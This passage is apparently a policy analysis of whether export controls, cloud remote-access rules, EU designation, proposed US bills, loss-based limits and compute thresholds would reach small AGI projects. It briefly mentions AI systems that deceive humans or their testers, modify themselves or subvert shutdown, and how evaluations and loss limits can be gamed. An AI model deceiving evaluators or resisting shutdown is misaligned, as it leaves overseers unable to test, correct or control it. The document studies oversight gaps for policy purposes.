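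OpenCog's contributors can therefore share their public code across borders freely. A secretive company with an unconventional design could usually share its code with foreign staff too. The withdrawn framework would have controlled only the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have affected a small project.

### Renting chips from abroad

For years, a company that couldn't import a chip could still rent one in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule narrows that position but does not abandon it. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence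 Technology* (2026) that it aims to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

An exporter or data center now needs a license if it knows that listed chips will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or parents in embargoed countries or Macau. If data centers are linked to work as one, their computing counts together. Data centers that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

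The limit is low for a frontier lab but high for a small project. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what Covenant-72B used, in about 39 days. The bureau wanted to prevent companies from training advanced models on rented American chips, and a group of 15 researchers in Shanghai would rarely need this much computing at once. A project from an allied country can rent any amount without a license under this rule.

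### Checks on who is renting

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have covered foreign customers from any country. US cloud companies would have had to collect and verify each foreign customer's identity, including the real owners of a company, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

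The department never finalized the proposal. Ansari describes the identity checks as a duty that Executive Order 14110 imposed, but cloud companies never had to perform them under that order. The order's revocation in January 2025 removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks also rested on a separate 2021 order, so the department could still return to them.

Even if the proposal had become law, a small American project renting from an American company would only have had to show that it was American, while a foreign project would have had to give its name, address and payment details. Neither would have had to say whether it was trying to build AGI.

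Executive Order 14110 also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This applied to clusters with fast connections between machines and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that capacity would take about 100,000 H100s, which could do 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours at full speed. No small project has anything like this, so the end of the order did not change what small projects had to report under this rule.

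Two members of Congress introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse of their services (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)). The bill targets foreign adversaries. A cloud company would have little reason to report a customer just for working on AGI, since many of its customers say they are doing that.

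Nvidia may know more about who is renting AI chips than any public body does. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that before allocating chips, Nvidia now asks specialist AI cloud companies for lists of their customers and how much computing each one needs. The evidence is weak, because Nvidia declined to comment and has published no such requirement.

### What a cloud company can see

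A cloud company already records how many chips each customer rented, what type they were and how long they ran, because it needs this information for billing. It also knows how the machines were connected and can measure their power use and network traffic. It can use these records to make a good estimate of the most computing the customer could have done.

A cloud provider can often tell from its measurements what kind of work its chips were doing. Ansari reports that researchers used such measurements to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The customers were cooperative, however, and accuracy falls when a training run is spread over several providers. No provider can see what a customer does on another company's machines or in the customer's own office.

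The records don't show what the model is for. A company training a customer-service chatbot and a company training what it hopes will become AGI could have nearly identical records. To tell them apart, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data, which would seriously invade the privacy of every customer it checked. Asking customers what they are training would be easier, but the provider would have to trust their answers.

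These methods are also less useful for projects that don't rely on scaling. A program like NARS, running on a rented ordinary processor, looks like any other small piece of business software. If a future brain-like system did use AI chips, its pattern of activity might not resemble that of the neural networks on which researchers have tested these methods.

### What checks would a 10²⁴ FLOP run meet?

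Suppose a nonprofit with ten staff wants to do a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly Byrnes's figure for a brain-like system. It rents H100s and gets 40% of their rated speed, so it needs

10²⁴ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 702,000 chip-hours

With 256 chips, the run takes about 114 days. At the price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, it costs $1.4 million. Prices vary with demand and contract length, and at $4 the run would cost $2.8 million. Failed runs and smaller experiments could easily double the total. This is too expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a nonprofit with one wealthy donor.

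The checks it meets depend on where it has its headquarters.

| Check | United States | Germany | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License to buy the 256 chips | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| License for an overseas data center to rent them out | No | No | No | No, because they provide about a third of the 12 million TPP limit |
| Identity check under the 2024 proposal, with a US provider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
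| Report under the former rule on large clusters | No | No | No | No |

Only the first two rows describe rules now in force. An exporter would need a license to ship the chips to a Brazilian project's office, but the project could rent the same chips in Virginia the next day. The American and German projects would face none of these checks today.

For a contract worth more than $1 million, the cloud company would probably still want a company name, a bank account and evidence that the customer could pay. But it would have no general duty to give this information to a regulator, and a regulator that didn't know about the project would have no reason to ask.

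Electricity use wouldn't make the project stand out either. Based on the earlier figure for a large cluster, 256 H100s and their servers would draw roughly 320 kilowatts before cooling, about as much as a large supermarket. That would be a small part of a commercial data center's total electricity use.

### How ready the hardware controls are

Ansari used published research and existing products to assess 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI hardware. The assessment sorts them into four levels of readiness, from controls that officials could use now to ideas with no clear way to build them. The table lists the main examples and adds what the controls at each level could do about small projects.

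| Readiness | Examples | What it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, export controls, power monitoring, site inspections | Projects that rent from a cooperating provider, cross a controlled border or are already known to officials |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Customer identity checks, location checks by software, chip registries | Anyone who rents or owns a listed chip, if the law includes small customers |
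| Needs research | Meters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, built-in off switches | Owners of new chips that contain the mechanism |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve, limits on connections between chips | Mainly large training runs |

Most of the controls that are ready to use require knowing a site's location in advance. Inspectors, for example, need a data center's address before they can visit it. Power monitoring can find a large site, but Ansari notes that it can't, by itself, distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing. Nobody has published figures for how often it would raise a false alarm.

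A meter inside each chip would count operations directly, so officials wouldn't have to rely on developers' own totals, as they do under existing compute thresholds. The H100 already has counters that engineers use to find faults, but they weren't designed to be secure against the chip's owner. According to estimates that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version, which would take another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, when the assessment appeared, the meters would become common between late 2031 and 2034.

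Older chips and gaming cards would still be in use then. A government could extend a registry or meter to gaming cards, but it would then be monitoring millions of video game players to find perhaps a few dozen AGI projects.

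## Licences, bans and other rules triggered by capability

A rule could apply to a project based only on what its system can do, regardless of the project's computers, money or location. Unlike rules based on compute, revenue or chips, such a capability trigger would in principle treat Soar on a laptop and a language model in a data center alike. But someone has to find out what the system can do, and that is much easier at a frontier lab than at a five-person project on GitHub.

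### How a capability trigger works

Officials have to know that a system exists before they can do anything about it. They then have to choose tests for the abilities that worry them, run the tests with enough effort to bring those abilities out, and act on the results. If any step fails, the system goes unregulated.

Many small projects would escape these rules because officials would not know to test them. Judging by the GCRI surveys, an official who relied on public searches might miss half of all small projects, and better tests would not help find them.

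Choosing tests is harder for unusual designs. Most tests of dangerous abilities consist of written questions or computer tasks described in ordinary language. NARS takes input in its own formal notation, so testers would have to translate the questions, and a low score might only reflect a poor translation. ARC-AGI's puzzles partly avoid this problem because a program can read a colored grid as a set of numbers, which allowed a tiny recursive network and OpenAI's largest models to take the same test. However, these puzzles don't test whether a system can help design a virus.

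Testing effort matters because a system may succeed only occasionally. If it completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, ten attempts have a 90% chance of all failing (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Testers would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Outside testers also need good access. A 2024 forum post, *claude 3 5 sonnet*, warned that testers with shallow access could miss abilities that users would later find with more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. A small project might willingly give testers full access, but its three authors may be the only people who know how to get good results from the program.

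Finally, officials must act while the test result is still accurate. Soar and NARS learn as they run, so a test describes them only as they are that day. If Byrnes is right about how quickly a brain-like system could improve, one that passed a yearly inspection in March could be dangerous by June.

### The EU's power to designate a model

The European Commission's power to designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP is already a capability trigger. The Commission can use it only if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

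Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as training cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on tests, including how many tasks it can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how independently it works and what tools it can use
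- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Suppose a ten-person company in Lyon releases a brain-like system that outperforms every frontier model after training on little data with 10²⁴ FLOP. Its compute, data and user numbers would all suggest a minor product, and it might have nothing comparable to a language model's parameters. The case for designating it would have to rest entirely on test results. Those could be enough, because a model doesn't have to score highly on every criterion and the Act doesn't exempt small companies from designation.

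The company's system would still have to count as a general-purpose AI model. If the company kept the system in its own lab, it would have a strong argument under the research exemption that the Commission couldn't designate the system.

The standard also rises as the most advanced models improve. A small team's model that equaled the best models of 2024 would be far behind today's, so its capabilities alone would hardly justify designation, even if they were dangerous when misused.

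Once the Commission suspects a model, its AI Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months. If the scientific panel alerts the Commission to a model, the alert must include a point of contact for the provider, which for an anonymous project might be only a username.

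### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a much broader capability trigger in Congress on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

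*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that sponsors Sanders and Casar published earlier that month, set a lower bar for superintelligence. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would have outlawed AGI itself, in the usual sense of the term. Under the definition in the bill as introduced, a system that only equaled people would not count as superintelligence.

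An AI system could still be illegal under the Sanders and Casar bill because of its "precursor" traits, which are those that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The best known is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams also mentions the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

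Reason writer Del Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their description current models have at least two of the forbidden traits. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled may not amount to "greatly" accelerating research, but a model needs only one trait to be illegal. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

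The objection about existing AI is persuasive, and it applies well beyond the frontier labs. A hobbyist who downloaded an open model that is good at hacking might "possess" a banned system. The self-modification criterion could even cover OpenCog Hyperon, whose programs can rewrite their own code. Prosecutors would have to show that this ability could lead to superintelligence, but the project's stated aim of building AGI would probably weaken its defense.

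The ban therefore has no size exemption and applies to any "person or entity". Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill's other main provisions apply only above a size threshold. The pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written its rules. Roll Call reports that firms would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

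According to the sponsors' summary, the department's job is to monitor "frontier AI systems at all stages of the lifecycle", so a small project could break the law without being one of the systems the department was set up to watch. The penalties might also make such a project harder to find. If five researchers realized that their program had acquired a banned trait, they could not report it without admitting to a serious crime. A grace period for reporting a system and shutting it down without punishment would give developers more reason to come forward.

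Even some supporters of stronger AI regulation oppose the ban. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says the proposal "clearly goes too far" and objects to a permanent ban by one country alone.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. President Trump could also veto it. Casar has suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Schlangen points out that the current bill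 uses that term once, without defining it.

### Testing and licensing before release

No US federal law requires a developer to get a license or pass a safety test before releasing a model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Trump's executive order on AI should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The later White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to give evaluators access but does not require a license either.

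A bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The tests would include determined attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the program would have to plan for extreme cases, including possible nationalization.

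The bill requires testing only for advanced systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Capability matters only for systems above that threshold, so a small project that built a dangerous system with less compute would never be tested.

A testing law can also place only weak constraints on the developers it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the center's staffing and tools.

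Extending such a scheme to small projects would quickly strain it. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs. If each released four models a year, the center would have 20 evaluations to do. If it also tested 125 small projects a year, a figure close to the earlier rough estimate for 2020, the total would be 145. Most of the extra work would go into programs that can't do much. Meanwhile, a frontier lab's deadline could pass and the lab could release a model untested. Testers would need a quick way to decide which small projects deserved a full evaluation.

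### Limits based on pretraining loss

The limits that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed would measure a model's ability more directly than compute does. The formula for pretraining loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_n) / n

where p₁ to p_n are the probabilities a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text. A lower loss means better predictions. The same measure often appears as perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four possibilities each time.

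*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that Pachocki published perplexity figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

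Pachocki also listed four problems, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses. Labs' figures are hard to compare, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, the measure ignores progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and his coauthors think a third party could solve the comparison problem by testing every lab's models on the same data.

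Kaplan argued in reply that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) gives an example of what loss can miss in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Labs could also use the time under a limit to find better training methods.

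Larsen and colleagues show how easily a developer could game a capability limit based on loss. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick at once, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick. They still support a limit, with competent auditors, as part of a wider scheme.

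The gap after pretraining is especially important for small projects. If a team downloads an open model and improves it with reinforcement learning, the system could become much better at hacking while the official measure, the original model's pretraining loss, stayed the same.

Another danger, Larsen and colleagues warn, is that someone could leak or steal methods that labs discover but can't use under the limit. A group that had never agreed to the limit could then improve quickly while the labs made no progress, although it would need enough computing power to benefit.

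Pretraining loss may not exist for a system that isn't a language model. It is calculated from the probability given to each next token, and NARS and Soar don't produce those probabilities. AXIOM, the program that learned arcade games, does predict what will happen next, but it predicts how objects move on a screen, so its errors can't be compared with errors in predicting code.

A general system that can predict text may still do so badly. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at the task than even a fairly small version of GPT-3. By that measure, a person would have looked less capable than a model that could barely hold a conversation. A brain-like AGI could be well within a loss limit for the same reason.

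### Amodei's principles for legislation

At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a US law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
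- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models, and the government could block their release, training or internal use.
- Evaluators would work inside frontier companies with roughly the access an employee has.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
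- The law would moderate how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do such research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest waiting far longer, perhaps nine months. They also want the government to learn to measure frontier capabilities itself, partly with private tests that are harder to game.

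The power to block training and internal use would close a gap in the EU's system, because it would apply before release. It would be especially useful for overseeing a secretive lab such as Safe Superintelligence, if the law counted the lab as a frontier company.

Small projects would probably remain exempt, since the testing and evaluation duties apply to frontier models and companies. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarizes Amodei's June proposals, under which testing begins above a compute threshold. He modeled that plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. US aviation rules also have a size exemption, under which a powered ultralight weighing less than 254 pounds needs no certificate. An aircraft's weight is a reasonable guide to the damage it can do, but compute is a poor guide for AI systems with new designs.

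According to Stanton, Amodei argues that the rules must be mandatory because a single company that didn't follow them could endanger everyone, however careful the others were. The same reasoning would apply to a small project with similar capabilities, though his principles don't appear to cover such projects.

The table compares the main rules and proposals. Where a size limit exists, it comes from the trigger and not from a separate exemption.

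| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Leaves out small projects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation | In force | Capability or impact of a general-purpose model | No, if the model is on the market |
| Ban on superintelligence and precursor traits | Bill in Congress | Capability | No |
| Pause and charters in the same bill | Bill in Congress | 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in Congress | 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
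| Pachocki's limits | Proposed commitment between labs | Pretraining loss and other measures | Yes, unless they join |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal for a law | Frontier models and companies | Probably |

### Whether capability rules treat all designs alike

Supporters of capability triggers can fairly claim that these rules, unlike compute thresholds, are neutral between designs. A law against systems that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack applies equally to a language model, a set of if-then rules and a simulated cortex, so lawmakers don't have to guess which method will work.

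Of the rules in the table, only the superintelligence ban comes close to this ideal. The EU can consider test results, but only for systems that meet its definition of a general-purpose AI model. Three of its seven criteria are about parameters, data and compute. The other US bill starts with compute, and pretraining loss applies only to models that predict tokens.

Even a neutral law that covered non-scaling projects would be harder to enforce against them than against frontier labs. Frontier labs publish test results, have thousands of customers and employ people who might report a problem, and officials know whom to ask for access. Officials would learn about a small project's abilities mainly if its developers told them, and the developers themselves might not know. For example, a university group that wants its program to solve puzzles has little reason to test whether it can hack into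 a bank.

### Whether others would notice a dangerous system

The best reply is that a system matters only once it becomes capable, and by then other people may notice. Missing a weak program does no harm. Developers would find it hard to keep a suddenly capable program secret, because a small team usually needs money and a researcher who has worked on one design for 30 years will want credit for it. If they sell access, customers and competitors will soon find out what the program can do, and if it attacks a company's computers, the company will investigate.

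This argument works well for projects that improve gradually and want attention, as most known ones seem to. It is weaker for a well-funded lab, which can stay silent for years, as Safe Superintelligence has. It also fails if someone uses a system privately. Unusual profits from share trading look like skill or luck, and the victim of a hack may blame criminals or a foreign government rather than a new kind of AI.

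How much protection this gives depends on timing. Suppose outsiders take three months to notice a new system, and officials need another three months to test it and three more to act. That nine-month response would be fast enough if the system took two years to go from its first impressive result to a dangerous level, but three months too late if it took only six months. Byrnes's lowest estimates would leave even less time, and a system that could deceive its testers might add to the delay.

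A government could shorten the delay by publishing a few tests that work on any kind of system and asking developers to report a passing score. Most projects would spend an afternoon on the tests and have nothing to report. Developers could still hide a result, but those who didn't understand what they had built would know whom to contact.

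## How far compute limits would have to fall to reach small projects

A government that can't find and test small AGI projects in time could try to cover them by lowering its compute threshold. Each tenfold cut reduces the cost of the cheapest run above the threshold about tenfold. A lower threshold covers more small projects, but also many more developers whose models pose no danger.

The table uses the earlier assumptions of $2 per chip-hour and H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. The counts come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models.

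| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of a run | Notable models above it by the end of 2023 | Examples that each cut would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | 0 | The largest frontier models |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 4 | Other frontier models |
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 19 | Stanford's Marin model |
| 10²³ | $140,000 | 54 | Covenant-72B and Consilience |
| 10²² | $14,000 | No count | Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1 |
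| 10²⁰ | $140 | No count | The Tiny Recursive Model |

None of these thresholds would cover Soar on a laptop. A laptop that performs 10¹² operations a second could do about 3 × 10¹⁹ in a year. One rented H100 could do the same in 22 hours for about $44. A threshold low enough to cover the laptop would also cover any student who rented an H100 for a day.

### How quickly the number of covered models grows

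Kumar and Manning start with the total computing available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that developers use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models above each threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
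|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 23 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar figures for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, with about 30 models above it by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment leveled off, or 528 if AI development were very profitable and spread among many companies.

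Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the database's compute figures are outside estimates. Such estimates were generally too high for Anthropic's recent models, so there may be fewer models above 10²⁶ FLOP than either forecast implies.

Some models above 10²⁵ FLOP won't fall under the EU's rules because, for example, their developers may release them only in China. But the forecasts also leave out companies that modify someone else's model, some of which may have duties of their own.

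A fixed compute threshold covers more developers every year, even if no one lowers it, because cheaper computing lets smaller companies train language models with enough computing to exceed it. Non-scaling projects come no closer to the threshold, because their need for computing doesn't grow with everyone else's.

### Why the counts miss small training runs

Epoch AI's database includes a model only if it meets at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. Most frontier models easily qualify. At the prices above, $1 million pays for about 7 × 10²³ operations, so a model trained with less compute has to meet another test.

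In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ operations, but it counted only 156 of them as notable. It warned that the number of published models at that level could easily be four times its projections. Unannounced models would add to the total. The projections also count a model and its further-trained versions as one, so they mostly leave out small teams that improve a downloaded model.

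Kumar and Manning's method has the same bias. They group models into bands, each containing models about ten times as large as those in the band below. If each band receives 10ᵏ times as much total computing as the band below it, the lower band contains

10 / 10ᵏ = 10¹⁻ᵏ

times as many models. In the database k is about 1, which means that each tenfold cut in the threshold adds roughly the same number of models. To correct for missing small models, Kumar and Manning also tried lower values. At k = 0.5, each band has about three times as many models as the one above it.

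If a band contains 50 models, cutting the threshold tenfold three more times would add 150 models when k is 1, but about 2,200 when k is 0.5. Nobody knows the value of k for all models, so a legislature that chose a very low threshold would have little idea how many people it would be regulating.

### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A regulator could keep the number of covered models steady by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. If that run used 10²⁷ operations, a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth as much compute would start at 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with the 90% ranges for those years spanning 6 to 35.

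That would suit an agency with a fixed staff, but the threshold would move further away from small projects every year. Suppose an ability takes the largest run today. The largest run then grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, while the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year. Developers could reach the ability below the threshold after

ln(10) / ln(3 × 4.6) ≈ 0.88 years

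or about ten and a half months. If the threshold stayed at a tenth of today's largest run, this would take 2.1 years.

One very large run could also exempt everyone else. If a company trained a model with 10²⁸ operations, the threshold would rise to 10²⁷, and rivals' new models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would be exempt even though they were no safer. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which labs usually keep secret.

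This kind of threshold suits risks that only the most advanced models pose, but it doesn't suit help with biological weapons, which remains dangerous even when dozens of ordinary models can provide it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed federal rules for developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if those developers either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike the state laws' revenue test, the spending test could place the heavier duties on a lab with no sales.

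Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described the draft as translating the framework's ideas into legislative language.

The next day David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the 10²⁵ threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. He agreed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

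Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, saying the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He also argued that big labs could absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than small firms could.

The forecasts support Sacks's point that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by itself would cover a growing number of companies, some of them fairly small. His comparison with leading models is weaker. Some of Anthropic's frontier models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so 10²⁵ is within a factor of ten of them. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ to spare start-ups would exempt those models too.

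Anthropic addresses the concern about start-ups with the second condition. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply "only" to models above the threshold from companies that also meet the revenue or spending test. A start-up that raised $100 million and spent $14 million on a training run would be exempt. If Congress kept both conditions, the law would cover most Silicon Valley companies only if they became very large AI businesses.

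Cimino's reply in October dealt mainly with critics who thought the bill too weak. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Commerce could not set its own standard for a safe model. Only Congress could then make the rules stricter. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the bill.

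That rigidity would matter more as training became cheaper. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and its framework suggests a capability threshold may eventually make sense. It also calls for a yearly review of which developers the law covers. But a capability threshold would still miss small projects if Congress kept the revenue and spending test.

### A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

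The strictest detailed proposal is a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute, a Berkeley group, has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work toward superintelligence until developers could build it safely. People could continue to use existing AI.

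The treaty has four main limits:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors monitor them.
- Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.
- Governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The first limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and it prohibits training above it rather than adding safety duties. It would rule out a model like Marin. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would need monitoring. Most of Covenant-72B's participants would probably also have to register their computers, since eight B200 chips are about as powerful as 18 H100s.

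The limit on clusters makes the ban on large runs easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the owner of an unregistered cluster would struggle to break the ban alone. But the same cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, and inspectors would have to rely on its owner to declare the run.

How much safety the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit provides depends on how much compute it takes to train a model with dangerous abilities. In the discussion that backslashN started after Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov gave a reason not to give up on compute limits yet. He supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that better methods had since cut the requirement to a third. Matching Fable 5 would then still take 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit.

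If the requirement kept falling threefold a year, it would reach 10²⁴ in 4.2 years. This helps explain why the treaty also limits research. If those research limits slowed the fall to, say, 1.3-fold a year, reaching 10²⁴ would take about 17.5 years.

Scher and colleagues think the treaty would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if countries had adopted it in 2025. They acknowledge that new methods could weaken it and that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

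### Aguirre's caps and liability rules

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would allow much larger models. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), he starts from the premise that the only known way to make powerful general AI is to train deep neural networks with massive amounts of computing. He wants prohibitions to have crisp definitions, and he prefers to control hardware for much the same reasons as Sastry and colleagues.

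The longer essay that contains this chapter proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s). Governments could enforce such caps partly through the chips. A chip might connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit cluster size, or it might stop after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new permit.

The training cap now looks high, at a thousand times the treaty's limit and more than ten times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Aguirre's premise also excludes the projects that worry Byrnes, which don't rely on scaling. If somebody found a second way to make general AI, the caps would apply only if it also needed a huge amount of computing.

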